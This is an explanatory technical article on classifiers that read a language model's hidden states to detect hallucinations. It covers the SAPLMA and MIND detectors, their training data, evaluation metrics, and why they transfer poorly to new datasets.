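# Hallucination detectors trained on a language model's hidden states, and why they fail on new data

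## Hidden states, hallucinations and trained detectors

A hidden-state hallucination detector is a small classifier that uses the numbers a language model computes internally while processing a text to score how likely that text is to be false. Many papers call this a "probe". Two early designs are SAPLMA (2023), trained on true and false statements, and MIND (2024), trained on automatically labelled Wikipedia continuations. These detectors often do well on new examples from the dataset they were trained on, but many do little better than chance on a different dataset. This is a serious problem when the detector is needed for text that nobody has checked.

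### From tokens to hidden states

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, first turns each token into a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention adds information from earlier positions to each vector, and a small neural network then adjusts each vector separately. The vector for token $i$ after layer $\ell$ is a hidden state, $h_{i,\ell}$. The model computes its probabilities for the next token from the final layer's hidden state at the most recent token.

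Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model common in this literature, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per hidden state, so a twenty-token sentence produces 640 vectors, or about 2.6 million numbers. Each state depends only on its own token and the tokens before it, so in "Paris is in Spain" the state over "Spain" can reflect the error but the state over "Paris" cannot.

A language model is trained only to predict the next token, so it isn't obvious why its hidden states would contain information about truth. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) argue in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, which introduced SAPLMA, that predicting text well requires this information. For example, "The sun orbits the Earth" is likely to be followed by a remark that people used to believe this, while the text after "The Earth orbits the sun" is more likely to move on to other planets. A model that predicts both continuations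 well must keep some trace of which kind of sentence came first.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, turned this into something one can count: false statements tend to occur near other false statements. In a corpus of annotated news articles, 2.09% of the events with a definite label were false. If those fell at random, two events from one article would both be false about 0.044% of the time. The real figure was 0.09%, roughly double. (The labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so this is loose evidence about falsehoods in general.)

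They then trained a one-layer transformer on artificial sequences of a subject, its attribute, a second subject and its attribute. With probability $\rho$ both attributes were correct; otherwise both were random. A model that infers from the first pair which case applies can lower its loss on the second attribute by up to the binary entropy of $\rho$, which peaks at one bit when $\rho = 0.5$. The toy model memorized the facts first, and its hidden states began to separate true sequences from false ones only later. In effect, the layer subtracts the attribute it finds from the attribute it has stored for that subject. When the two match, they largely cancel and leave a shorter vector. A normalization step then rescales all vectors to the same length, which turns the difference in length into one that a linear classifier can detect. "True" in this toy setup means only "frequent with that subject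 in training", and the hidden states of a real model may well track a similar property, agreement with what the training text usually says.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, looked for the hidden states that carry information about whether a statement is true. They asked Llama-2-13B to judge the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada", then replaced single hidden states with those from a run where "Toronto" took the place of "Chicago", and measured how far the answer moved towards TRUE. Three groups of states mattered: those over the city name, those over the statement's last word and the full stop after it, and those at the very end of the prompt, where the answer forms. They also tested whether the states only reflect how probable the text is. After "The city of Paris is not in", the larger Llama-2-70B rates "France" the most likely country, although it makes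 the sentence false. Detectors trained to tell probable from improbable text did worse than chance on some datasets of this kind, so the states must hold some information about truth beyond how probable the words are.

The model can still write the falsehood because it commits to one token at a time. Azaria and Mitchell give the example of a sentence that opens with "Pluto is the smallest". Each word is plausible given the ones before it, but there is hardly any true way to finish the sentence.

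### Two meanings of "hallucination"

A factuality hallucination is a false claim about the world, while a faithfulness hallucination departs from a document or instruction that the user supplied. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example of the second kind, in which a summary claims that the US drug regulator rejected the first Ebola vaccine, although the original article reported that the regulator approved it in 2019. Older research on generated text tended to use "hallucination" in this second sense, and *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) defines faithfulness as the opposite of hallucination. Falsehoods about the world became a more prominent concern with chatbots, which often answer without any document, and *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) uses the two senses as its main categories.

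A summary that adds a fact missing from the article is unfaithful to it, even if the fact is correct. If the summary instead repeats the article's own mistake, it is faithful but false. Azaria and Mitchell set out to detect falsehood regardless of any input. The labels in RAGTruth, a widely used benchmark of nearly 18,000 responses from six models, mark whatever the supplied passages do not support. A detector learns to find the fault that its training labels mark, so if someone trains it on falsehood and tests it on unfaithfulness, or the reverse, part of any drop in its score comes from the change in definition.

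### The recipe

Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, a benchmark of 16 detection methods on 17 datasets, define the task as finding a function $G(Q, A)$ that returns 0 when the answer $A$ agrees in meaning with a truthful answer to $Q$, and 1 otherwise. A trained detector approximates $G$ from hidden states, in five steps:

1. Collect texts and label each one, 1 for hallucinated and 0 for correct. The labels come from human checkers or from an automatic rule, in which case they are pseudo-labels.
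2. Run the language model over each text and save the hidden states. The model's own weights stay fixed.
3. Pick a layer and a token position, so that each text becomes one vector $h$. Averaging over all the tokens of an answer is a common alternative to picking a single position.
4. Fit a classifier that predicts the label from $h$.
5. For a new text, compute $h$ in the same way and let the classifier output a score.

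The classifier is often logistic regression:

$$s = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $w$ holds one weight for each number in the hidden state and $b$ is a constant. The vector $w$ defines a direction, and the score depends only on how far $h$ lies along it, so the detector is linear. The main alternative is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network that can learn a curved boundary. SAPLMA uses one with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units.

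### Scores, thresholds and AUROC

A detector flags an item as hallucinated when the item's score is above a threshold. Accuracy is the share of items it classifies correctly, so it depends on the threshold. AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold, is the chance that a randomly chosen hallucinated item scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1.0 for a perfect ranking.

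Suppose a detector scores eight answers:

| Answers | Scores |
|---|---|
| Four hallucinated | 0.45, 0.40, 0.35, 0.20 |
| Four correct | 0.30, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 |

A hallucinated answer can be paired with a correct one in 16 ways. The hallucinated answer scores higher in every pair but one, where it scores 0.20 and the correct answer scores 0.30, so the AUROC is 15/16, or 0.94. Yet at a threshold of 0.5 the detector flags nothing and classifies four of the eight answers correctly, the same accuracy expected from random guessing. At a threshold of 0.32, it classifies seven correctly.

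Azaria and Mitchell tested the SAPLMA detector on 245 sentences that OPT-6.7b, a language model from Facebook, had generated. Using the model's last layer, the detector reached an AUROC of 0.76 but an accuracy of only 62%. SAPLMA outputs the probability that a sentence is *true*. With a threshold of 0.5, it classified about 70% of the sentences as true, but fewer than half were. Azaria and Mitchell then used 30% of the sentences to find a better threshold, which required labelled examples from the new data. The new threshold was near 0.87, and accuracy on the remaining sentences was 71%.

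A detector's results also depend on how common hallucinations are. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) tested a detector on RAGTruth answers by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo, of which only about 10% contained unsupported content. AUROC was above 0.8 for both models, but the F1 score at a threshold of 0.5 was about 0.40. F1 combines the share of flags that are right with the share of hallucinations caught.

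### Which layer, which token, which classifier

Studies disagree on which tokens and layers a detector should read. In the MIND paper, *Unsupervised Real-Time Hallucination Detection based on the Internal States*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that the last token at the last layer gave 71.2% accuracy on Llama-2-13B-Chat, against 69.9% for the average over all tokens at that layer. Rathmayr and colleagues found that averaging did better, by a much larger margin. With Qwen2.5-14B, averaging over the response gave an AUROC of 0.80 at a middle layer and 0.74 at the final layer, while the second-to-last token alone reached only 0.70 at its best layer. The texts probably explain some of this difference, because MIND's training examples are single short continuations, whereas a RAGTruth response can go wrong anywhere in several sentences.

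The best layer also varies by model. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) found it at layer 14 for Llama-3.1-8B, 16 for Mistral-7B and 18 for Qwen2.5-7B. To account for this, *PARALLAX* (2026) saves hidden states at four depths between 60% and 85% of the way through the model's layers.

A simple classifier seems to be enough. Lee and colleagues compared logistic regression with twelve more elaborate designs across three models and three datasets. Logistic regression matched or beat all of them, with a mean AUROC of 0.952. They tested on pairs of correct and hallucinated responses and limit their claim to that setting.

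Logistic regression does need constraints to keep it from overfitting. A Qwen2.5-14B hidden state has 5,120 numbers, and Rathmayr and colleagues had 15,090 labelled responses to fit. Without added constraints, their detector ranked the training data almost perfectly (0.9995) but scored 0.80 on the test set. Compressing each state to 512 numbers before fitting raised the test score to 0.89, and a stronger penalty on large weights did about as well.

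The trained detector is also sensitive to changes in its input. During development, Rathmayr and colleagues accidentally ran the language model at a different numeric precision from the one used in training, and AUROC fell by between 0.02 and 0.16. They had not tried a detector on another model's hidden states, but expected it to fail. However, the hidden states don't have to come from the model that wrote the answer. In their design, a separate "observer" model reads the finished answer, so the detector can check answers from closed models such as GPT-4.

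### Why train a detector at all

Several methods of detecting hallucinations need no training. The one that needs the least computation flags text whose tokens the model gave low probability. Another samples several answers to the same question and measures how far they agree. One can also ask the model whether the statement is true.

Each of these methods has a weakness. Raw probability depends heavily on length and word choice. For example, OPT-6.7b gave "Humans don't need water" a probability about 400,000 times higher than "H2O is water, which is essential for humans". Sampling takes more computation, five to ten times as much in one well-known version. Asking a model directly can be less accurate than reading its hidden states. Rathmayr and colleagues asked the same four observer models whose states fed their detectors, and got AUROCs from 0.42 to 0.73, against 0.88 to 0.89 from the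 hidden states. They used one untuned prompt, so better prompting would narrow the gap. A stronger model can also reverse it. When GPT-4 was asked in 2023 about the OPT sentences above, it was right 84% of the time, well ahead of SAPLMA.

Trained detectors are appealing because they need little more than one forward pass (a single run of the text through the model). If the model has just generated the text, the hidden states already exist, and a linear detector adds one multiplication of two vectors, which Rathmayr and colleagues timed at under half a millisecond. Trained detectors are also often more accurate than other methods, though not always. On question answering with Llama-3.1-8B, Li and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.81 for the trained detector SAPLMA, 0.76 for token probabilities and 0.74 for the best sampling method. On a multilingual test, SAPLMA scored 0.68 and a sampling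 method scored 0.74.

### In distribution and out of it

Li and colleagues split each dataset into training and test parts. This is in-distribution testing, where the test items are new but come from the same dataset or source as the training items. Distribution shift is any systematic difference between the training data and the data the detector is later used on. Transfer is how well a detector trained on one dataset works on another without retraining.

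Detectors can transfer very poorly to new data. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) trained a logistic regression detector on Llama-2-7B's hidden states for RAGTruth. It had an AUROC of 0.80 on RAGTruth's test items, but the same kind of detector scored 0.51 on SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions.

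The shift can lie in any of these:

- Topic: the training statements are about cities and the later ones about chemical elements.
- Wording: the facts stay the same and the phrasing changes, as when *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) applies detectors to transformed versions of familiar statements.
- Grammar: the later statements contain "not", or join two claims with "and" or "or".
- Task: the training texts answer questions and the later ones summarize articles.
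- Source of the text: a person or a program composed the training statements, and the language model generated the later ones itself.

Moving between real datasets usually changes several things at once. RAGTruth includes summaries and descriptions of structured records, while SQuAD consists of short questions about a passage, so the task, topic and prompt format all differ. The fall to 0.51 alone doesn't show which difference caused it.

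## SAPLMA: a detector trained on written true and false statements

SAPLMA stands for "Statement Accuracy Prediction, based on Language Model Activations". Amos Azaria of Ariel University and Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University released it in April 2023. They wanted to run a small classifier alongside a language model so that the system could mark a false sentence, or delete it and write another. To train the classifier, they needed sentences on several unrelated topics that were clearly true or false without reference to any document. They found no such dataset, so they built one.

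### The True-False dataset

The dataset has 6,084 sentences, about half of them true, on six topics: cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. Azaria and Mitchell made the sentences for five of the topics from tables, such as a periodic table with one row per element and one column per property (atomic number, symbol, standard state and so on). They made true sentences by putting a value from the table into a template, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1". For a false sentence, they used the value from another row, chosen at random, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". If the other row had the same value, they drew again.

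Random swaps can produce absurd sentences. In one of the false animal sentences, the whale has a long, tubular snout and is good at digging up termites.

The 612 scientific facts came from ChatGPT rather than from a table. Azaria and Mitchell asked it for well-known facts, such as "The sky is often cloudy when it's going to rain", and then for the opposite of each, in this case that the sky is often clear when it's going to rain. Two people checked the sentences, and Azaria and Mitchell removed 48 facts that at least one checker had questioned.

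### The classifier and the held-out topic

Azaria and Mitchell fed each sentence separately to a language model and saved the hidden state at the last token. They used two models, OPT-6.7b and Llama-2-7B, which both have 32 layers. They expected the early layers to hold mostly low-level information about the text and the last layer to hold mostly information for predicting the next token, but they did not know which layer would work best. So they trained a separate classifier for each of layers 16, 20, 24, 28 and 32.

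The classifier is an MLP with layers of 256, 128 and 64 units and about 1.1 million weights. Its sigmoid output is the estimated probability that the sentence is true. Azaria and Mitchell trained the classifier for five epochs (passes through the data) and did not tune any of these settings.

For each topic, Azaria and Mitchell trained the classifier on the other five topics and tested it on the one left out. A classifier tested on familiar topics could do well by learning which subjects go with which properties, such as which cities are in which countries. That knowledge doesn't help with chemical elements, so success on a held-out topic has to come from something more general. They took this to be the language model's own representation of whether a statement is true.

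### Results on written statements

The best average accuracy was 0.71 for OPT-6.7b (layer 20) and 0.83 for Llama-2-7B (layer 16). Guessing would give about 0.50. Azaria and Mitchell chose the best layer using these same test scores, so the averages are slightly inflated.

| Held-out topic | Sentences | OPT-6.7b, layer 20 | Llama-2-7B, layer 16 | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 1,458 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.54 |
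| Companies | 1,200 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| Inventions | 876 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| Scientific facts | 612 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| Chemical elements | 930 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Animals | 1,008 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.52 |
| Average | | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.54 |

As a control, the last column shows an identical classifier that Azaria and Mitchell trained on vectors for the same sentences from BERT, an older Google language model. In the preprint, *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When its Lying* (2023), they expected this classifier to do very badly because BERT's vectors mainly reflect what a sentence is about. Its average of 0.54 suggests that the wording of the sentences gives few cues about their truth that carry over from one topic to another.

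Prompting OPT-6.7b with three or five labelled examples also gave an average of 0.54. Another method compared how probable a sentence was after "It is true that" and after "It is false that", and averaged 0.56.

In a second control, Azaria and Mitchell tested whether the classifier was simply memorizing its training sentences. With OPT's layer 20, it reached 86.4% accuracy on its training data. When they shuffled the true and false labels at random, leaving nothing to learn except individual sentences, training accuracy fell to 62.5%. They concluded that the network lacks the capacity to overfit completely and must rely on real patterns. They are right about the patterns, but their claim about capacity is doubtful, because a network with 1.1 million weights could probably memorize some 5,000 random labels if it trained for longer than five epochs. The control also doesn't show what the patterns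 are. Accuracy fell from 86.4% on the training sentences to 71% on new topics, so a good part of what the classifier learned did not apply to those topics.

The scores differ widely between topics. Azaria and Mitchell suspected that the models had seen more texts about cities and companies during training than about elements and less common animals, but they did not test this.

The dataset looks easy with newer language models. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* trained a similar MLP on Llama 3.1 8B's hidden states and measured an AUROC of at least 0.96 on the original sentences. Researchers still use both the dataset and the method. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) trains deception detectors on the True-False sentences, and *A statistical measure of trust in generative AI* (2026) uses a simplified SAPLMA as a baseline for checking medical answers.

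### What stays the same when the topic changes

Holding out a topic changes little besides the subject matter. Each sentence is still a short statement that the model reads by itself. In five of the six topics, the sentences follow a template that usually puts the property at the end, so the error is usually where the classifier reads the hidden state. The false sentences in those topics all come from random swaps. A classifier could therefore do well on a new topic by detecting that the last words fit the subject poorly, but it would then miss false statements that sound right and flag true ones that sound odd.

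The scientific facts are some evidence against this reading. They follow no template, and ChatGPT wrote their false versions. Classifiers trained only on the five template topics reached 0.68 on the scientific facts with OPT and 0.83 with Llama, close to the averages for all topics. But ChatGPT's false versions often sound odd too, as in "Ice sinks in water due to its higher density".

Azaria and Mitchell also scored a few sentences of their own, and some of the results hint at the problem. SAPLMA gave "Kevin Durant is a basketball player" a 0.99 probability of being true. When they replaced "basketball player" with "basketeer", a rare word they gave as a synonym, the probability dropped to 0.05. A misspelling of Durant's name lowered it only to 0.71. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* notes that later work found SAPLMA also fails on negated versions of its training sentences.

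### Sentences the model generated itself

The first recorded transfer failure of SAPLMA is in the original paper. Azaria and Mitchell built the detector to check text that a language model writes, so they also tested it on such text. They gave OPT-6.7b a true statement from outside the dataset and let it write the next sentence, always choosing the most probable next token. After they removed sentences that made no factual claim, 245 remained. Three judges checked these by searching the web and agreed about 98% of the time. By majority vote, they judged 48.6% to be true.

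Azaria and Mitchell trained the classifier on the whole True-False dataset and applied it to the 245 sentences. Because a model's own sentences should resemble its training data, they expected results close to those for cities and companies, where accuracy had been 0.81. The table shows their results for each layer of OPT-6.7b, next to the average for held-out topics.

| Layer | Held-out topics: accuracy | Generated: accuracy at 0.5 | Generated: AUROC | Tuned threshold | Generated: accuracy at tuned threshold |
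|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| 24 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| 28 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| 32 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.71 |

The threshold was the first of two problems. The scores were too high at all five layers, as in the earlier example from the last layer, and raising the threshold increased accuracy by six to nine points.

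The second was the choice of layer. Layer 20 had been the best for written statements, but layer 28 was the best for generated ones. Someone who had chosen layer 20 from the earlier results would have got 60% accuracy on generated statements, or 66% after tuning. Azaria and Mitchell called this "somewhat perplexing" and offered no explanation. The tuned accuracies rest on about 170 sentences, so differences of a point or two between layers mean little, but the AUROC column shows the same general shift towards later layers.

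Azaria and Mitchell attributed the drop in accuracy to generated sentences being looser than template sentences, which are clearly true or false, so that their truth can be a matter of interpretation. For example, the judges marked "Lima gets an average of 1 hour of sunshine per day" as false, but Azaria and Mitchell said it is true in winter. They also suggested that the classifier may accept any sentence that seems plausible.

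The second suggestion fits the evidence better. If many of the sentences were ambiguous, the judges probably wouldn't have agreed 98% of the time. A random swap usually produces an improbable sentence, whereas a model that always picks the most probable next token makes errors that it assigns high probability. A classifier that had learned to detect improbable sentences would miss most of those errors, which would explain why SAPLMA classified too many of the sentences as true.

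Azaria and Mitchell chose not to remedy this by training on generated sentences, because the classifier could then learn which types of sentence the model tends to get right or wrong. They thought this would be useful in practice and would probably give much higher accuracy, but it would not have answered their question of whether the hidden states represent truth in general.

### A retest on more realistic data

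Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, first repeated the original experiments with 20 classifiers per layer for each model and got closely matching results. The best averages on held-out topics were again 0.71 for OPT and 0.83 for Llama, and the later layers again did best on the 245 generated sentences.

Servedio and colleagues then criticized the True-False dataset. Its false sentences are often silly ("The zebra uses flying for locomotion"), and some properties have very few possible values, such as solid, liquid or gas, which makes some sentences easier to judge than others. The dataset also isn't tailored to the facts a given language model has learned. If a model never learned a fact, its hidden states cannot show whether a sentence about it is true. The researchers built two new kinds of test data to address these problems.

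The first kind keeps the templates but makes the false sentences more plausible. It relies on perplexity, which measures how unexpected a model finds a text. For a sentence $u$ of $N$ tokens,

$$\mathrm{PPL}(u) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(u_i \mid u_{<i})\right),$$

where $P(u_i \mid u_{<i})$ is the probability the model gives to token $i$ after the tokens before it. A low perplexity means that the model finds the sentence likely. The procedure had four steps:

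1. Take a true sentence and put every other value from the dataset for that property in its place, which gives a set of false candidates.
2. Drop the fact unless the true sentence is among the 10% of candidates with the lowest perplexity. Servedio and colleagues took a low rank as a sign that the model had learned the fact.
3. Keep only the false candidates whose perplexity is less than 1.1 times that of the true sentence.
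4. Pick one of the most likely candidates at random, with a probability proportional to $e^{-p}$, where $p$ is the candidate's perplexity rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

For tantalum, whose symbol is Ta, the original dataset used the false symbol Cs, and the new procedure chose Tm. The procedure produced about 1,600 sentences per model, on five topics. It excluded the scientific facts because they had no table.

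The second kind of data is the models' own answers to TriviaQA, a large set of quiz questions. Each model answered every question ten times in a full sentence, and GPT-4o mini compared each answer with the correct one. Servedio and colleagues kept only the questions that the model got right about half the time. They reasoned that a model with mixed results has learned the fact but tends to hallucinate, whereas a model that is always wrong has not learned it. Each question therefore gave both true and false sentences, such as "Guinevere was married to Arthur" and "Lancelot was married to Guinevere". This produced about 5,000 sentences per model, nearly as many as the True-False dataset contains.

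The table shows average accuracy at a threshold of 0.5. For the first three rows, the classifier was again trained on every topic except the one it was tested on. For the last row, it was trained on questions from 13 quiz websites and tested on questions from a fourteenth.

| Training data | Test data | Llama-2-7B, layer 16 | OPT-6.7b, layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original sentences | Original sentences, same five topics | 0.83 | 0.72 |
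| Original sentences | Plausible falsehoods | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Plausible falsehoods | Plausible falsehoods | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| Generated trivia answers | Generated trivia answers | 0.59 | 0.58 |

The classifier's accuracy fell by seven to nine points when the false statements were more plausible, so implausibility accounts for part of SAPLMA's original score but not most of it. With Llama, accuracy fell from 0.79 to 0.58 on animals but only from 0.92 to 0.89 on cities. The new animal set has just 116 sentences, so its figure is rough. The true effect of plausibility may be somewhat larger, because the new data also leave out facts that the model seems not to have learned, which should make the test easier. Still, the false sentences in the new data often had lower perplexity than the true ones, so the classifier must have used more than the text's likelihood to reach 0.74.

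The detector nearly failed on generated answers. Llama's averages ranged from 0.56 to 0.59 across the five layers, and tuning the threshold did not help. The scores were also unstable. The detector gave the true statement "Roquefort cheese is made from sheep's milk" a 0.79 probability of being true, but it gave the false version with cow's milk 0.85. A rephrased version of the true statement got 0.49.

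A mismatch between training and test data explains little of this, though Servedio and colleagues describe it as a failure to generalize to generated text. At layer 20, the OPT classifier scored 0.57 on the trivia answers after training on the True-False dataset, and 0.58 after training on other trivia answers. Azaria and Mitchell had expected training on generated sentences to make the classifier much more accurate, but here it brought almost no improvement.

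Results on two smaller sets of generated answers were similar but are weaker evidence. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, classifiers trained on half of the answers scored between 0.48 and 0.54 on the other half. For OPT, each half had only about 165 sentences. On five topics from SQuAD 2.0, scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.56, with a few hundred training sentences at most. A network with a million weights might well fail when trained on so little data, even if the hidden states contained the information.

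The low trivia scores are probably due largely to how Servedio and colleagues selected the questions. In ordinary question-answering data, a detector can gain accuracy just by recognizing hard questions, since answers to those are more often wrong. Recognizing hard questions doesn't help here, because each question has about as many right answers as wrong ones. The selection also excludes questions that a model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong, both of which are common in real use. This may be part of the reason Li and colleagues measured a much higher AUROC of 0.81 for SAPLMA on question answering, although they also used a newer language model.

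## MIND: a detector trained on automatically labelled Wikipedia continuations

In 2024, Su and colleagues at Tsinghua University and the Beijing Institute of Technology introduced MIND (from "Modeling of INternal states for hallucination Detection"), a detector meant to score a language model's text while the model is still writing it. They trained it on text the model had written, which Azaria and Mitchell had chosen not to do with SAPLMA. Checking generated sentences by hand is expensive, and it would have to be repeated for every new model because a detector fits only the language model whose hidden states it was trained on. MIND avoids this checking by having the model continue Wikipedia articles and comparing the result with the original text.

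### The labelling rule

The procedure for one training example has four steps:

1. Take an article from WikiText-103, a collection of good-quality Wikipedia articles.
2. Find its named entities (people, places, organizations, dates and so on) with spaCy, a standard language-processing library, and pick one at random. It must come after the article's first sentence and must not open a sentence.
3. Cut the article just before that entity and let the language model continue. Keep only the first sentence of the continuation, with its hidden states.
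4. Label the continuation correct (0) if it begins with the original entity, and hallucinated (1) if the entity appears nowhere in it. Drop it if the entity appears only later.

In one example from the paper, the Wikipedia article on Einstein is cut off after "he secured a permanent position at the". The original continues with "Swiss Patent Office", but the model writes "University of Zurich", so MIND labels the continuation a hallucination.

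The rule can also go wrong. Suppose an article on Charles Darwin contains the sentence "In December 1831 he set sail from Plymouth aboard HMS Beagle", and the cut falls before "Plymouth". Five possible continuations would get these labels:

| Continuation | True? | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Plymouth aboard HMS Beagle. | Yes | Correct |
| Liverpool aboard HMS Beagle. | No | Hallucinated |
| England aboard HMS Beagle. | Yes | Hallucinated |
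| Plymouth aboard HMS Victory. | No | Correct |
| the port of Plymouth aboard HMS Beagle. | Yes | None (dropped) |

The rule labels "England" as hallucinated even though it is true, because the rule compares the continuation with the article and not with the facts. It also wrongly labels "Plymouth aboard HMS Victory" as not hallucinated, because it doesn't check anything after the entity. Dropping unclear cases, such as "the port of Plymouth", removes some errors. However, the pseudocode in the paper's appendix doesn't drop these cases and labels every continuation that doesn't begin with the entity as hallucinated.

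Srey, Wu and Luu (2025), in *Unsupervised Hallucination Detection by Inspecting Reasoning Processes*, criticize the rule for this reason. They give the example of the continuation "Marie Curie was the first woman to win a Davy Medal", which they say is true. The rule labels it a hallucination because the article named something else. They argue that such labels teach a detector whether entities match rather than whether a statement is true. Su and colleagues did not report how often their labels are wrong, so the size of the problem is unknown.

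The labelling errors probably aren't random. They should be most common where a sentence could truthfully continue in many ways, which is also where the model is unsure what comes next. A detector could therefore do fairly well on the pseudo-labels just by recognizing the model's uncertainty. Uncertainty often accompanies factual errors, but a detector that relied on it would miss mistakes the model makes confidently.

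### In what sense MIND is unsupervised

"Unsupervised" usually describes training without labels. MIND's classifier does have labels, and it learns from them in the ordinary way, by minimizing the binary cross-entropy

$$\mathcal{L} = -\left[\,y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\right],$$

where $y$ is the pseudo-label and $p$ is the classifier's estimated probability of a hallucination. Su and colleagues call the method unsupervised because nobody has to label anything by hand. The supervision comes indirectly from the people who wrote the Wikipedia articles.

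This makes it easy to build a new detector for each language model. In BASIS Independent's *4. Scaling Up* (2026), a student reran the released code on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and generated 6,000 training items in just under four hours. The drawback is that the rule needs a trustworthy text to compare with. Encyclopedia articles provide one, but there is no obvious equivalent for tasks such as open-ended requests for advice.

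### Features, classifier and running cost

To decide which hidden states to use, Su and colleagues trained a classifier on 5,000 continuations by Llama-2-13B-Chat and tested it on another 5,000.

| Hidden states | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| First layer, average over all tokens | 65.3% |
| First and last layers, average over all tokens | 69.3% |
| Last layer, average over all tokens | 69.9% |
| Average over all layers, last token | 69.9% |
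| Average over all layers and all tokens | 70.5% |
| Last layer, last token | 71.2% |
| Last layer, average over all tokens combined with last token | 71.9% |

MIND uses the last token at the last layer. The combination in the bottom row did slightly better, but the difference was close to sampling error. The MIND paper did not test any middle layer separately, although SAPLMA had worked best with middle layers on written statements.

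These accuracies measure agreement with the pseudo-labels, not with human judgements. The classifier reaches 65.3% on the first layer's states, where the model has done very little processing and the averaged states mostly reflect which words the text contains. If the two classes were about equally common, as they are in the released code's training data, a good part of what the classifier learned could come from vocabulary.

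The classifier is almost the same MLP as SAPLMA's, but with two outputs instead of one. During training, 20% of its inputs are randomly dropped to reduce overfitting. The number of layers made little difference, with accuracy between 71.6% and 72.9% for networks of two to six layers. Accuracy rose from 69.3% with 1,024 training examples to 72.4% with 4,096, but was 71.9% with 5,120. It could have levelled off this low and this early because many of the labels are wrong, or because the hidden states lack the necessary information.

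MIND adds little to the running time. Llama-2-7B-Chat took 1.52 seconds on average to write a response, and the detector took another 0.05 seconds, about 3% more. Asking GPT-4 to check the response took 4.3 seconds. SelfCheckGPT, a method that samples further responses and looks for disagreements with the first, took 15 to 27 seconds, depending on the version.

### The released code follows a different procedure

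The instructions for the released code, copied in Ecosyste.ms' *MIND* (2024), describe another way of making the training data. The "correct" examples are original Wikipedia sentences, and the "hallucinated" ones are the same sentences with an entity replaced by a wrong one that the model predicted. According to BASIS Independent's *3. MIND* (2026), an account by the same student, the code looks for the substitute among the model's most probable predictions, then runs each sentence through the model again to collect the hidden states.

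The features also differ. The code separately saves the last layer's states averaged over all tokens and the last token's states averaged over all layers. *EnsemHalDet* (2026) uses the official code as a baseline for detecting hallucinations in models that process both images and text. It likewise reports that MIND joins an average over the last layer to the last token's state.

The paper's main results probably come from this version. The code's instructions list a score of 78.76 for Llama-2-7B on the benchmark described below, and the paper lists 0.7876. If so, half of the training sentences were written by people, and MIND is less different from SAPLMA than the paper suggests. A detector trained this way could also learn to tell Wikipedia's wording from the model's, whether or not the model's wording is false.

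### The HELM benchmark

Su and colleagues tested MIND on their own benchmark, HELM, which is unrelated to Stanford's better-known benchmark of the same name. It contains text by six language models: Falcon-40B, GPT-J-6B, OPT-6.7b, Llama-2-7B, and the 7B and 13B versions of Llama-2-Chat. Each model received the title and first sentence of a Wikipedia article and wrote a continuation of up to 128 tokens.

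Human annotators split the continuations into sentences and checked each one against Wikipedia, then against Google's results if Wikipedia had no answer. They were not allowed to use chatbots. Two people judged every sentence, and Su and colleagues kept only the sentences on which both agreed. This left about 3,400 sentences from about 1,200 passages (the paper's totals are slightly inconsistent). A passage counts as hallucinated if any of its sentences does. The benchmark also includes each model's hidden states, so other researchers can test detectors without running the models.

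HELM's human labels make it a much better test of truth than the pseudo-labels. But HELM is close to in-distribution for MIND, because its articles also come from WikiText-103. Although none of them appear in MIND's training data, the style and the task of continuing an article are the same. SAPLMA was trained on short, isolated statements, mostly built from templates, so HELM differs from its training data in nearly every way.

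### MIND and SAPLMA on HELM

The table gives the Pearson correlation between each detector's scores and the human labels for single sentences. A value of 1 would mean that the scores rise exactly in line with the labels, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. The SelfCheckGPT column gives results for its best version. The last two columns concern a separate problem with the paper's "AUC" figures.

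| Language model | MIND | SelfCheckGPT | SAPLMA | Sentences listed as correct | SAPLMA's "AUC" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-40B | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.02 | 50% | 0.51 |
| GPT-J-6B | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.05 | 70% | 0.70 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 57% | 0.58 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.01 | 50% | 0.41 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.00 | 45% | 0.30 |
| OPT-6.7b | 0.48 | 0.33 | −0.14 | 68% | 0.62 |

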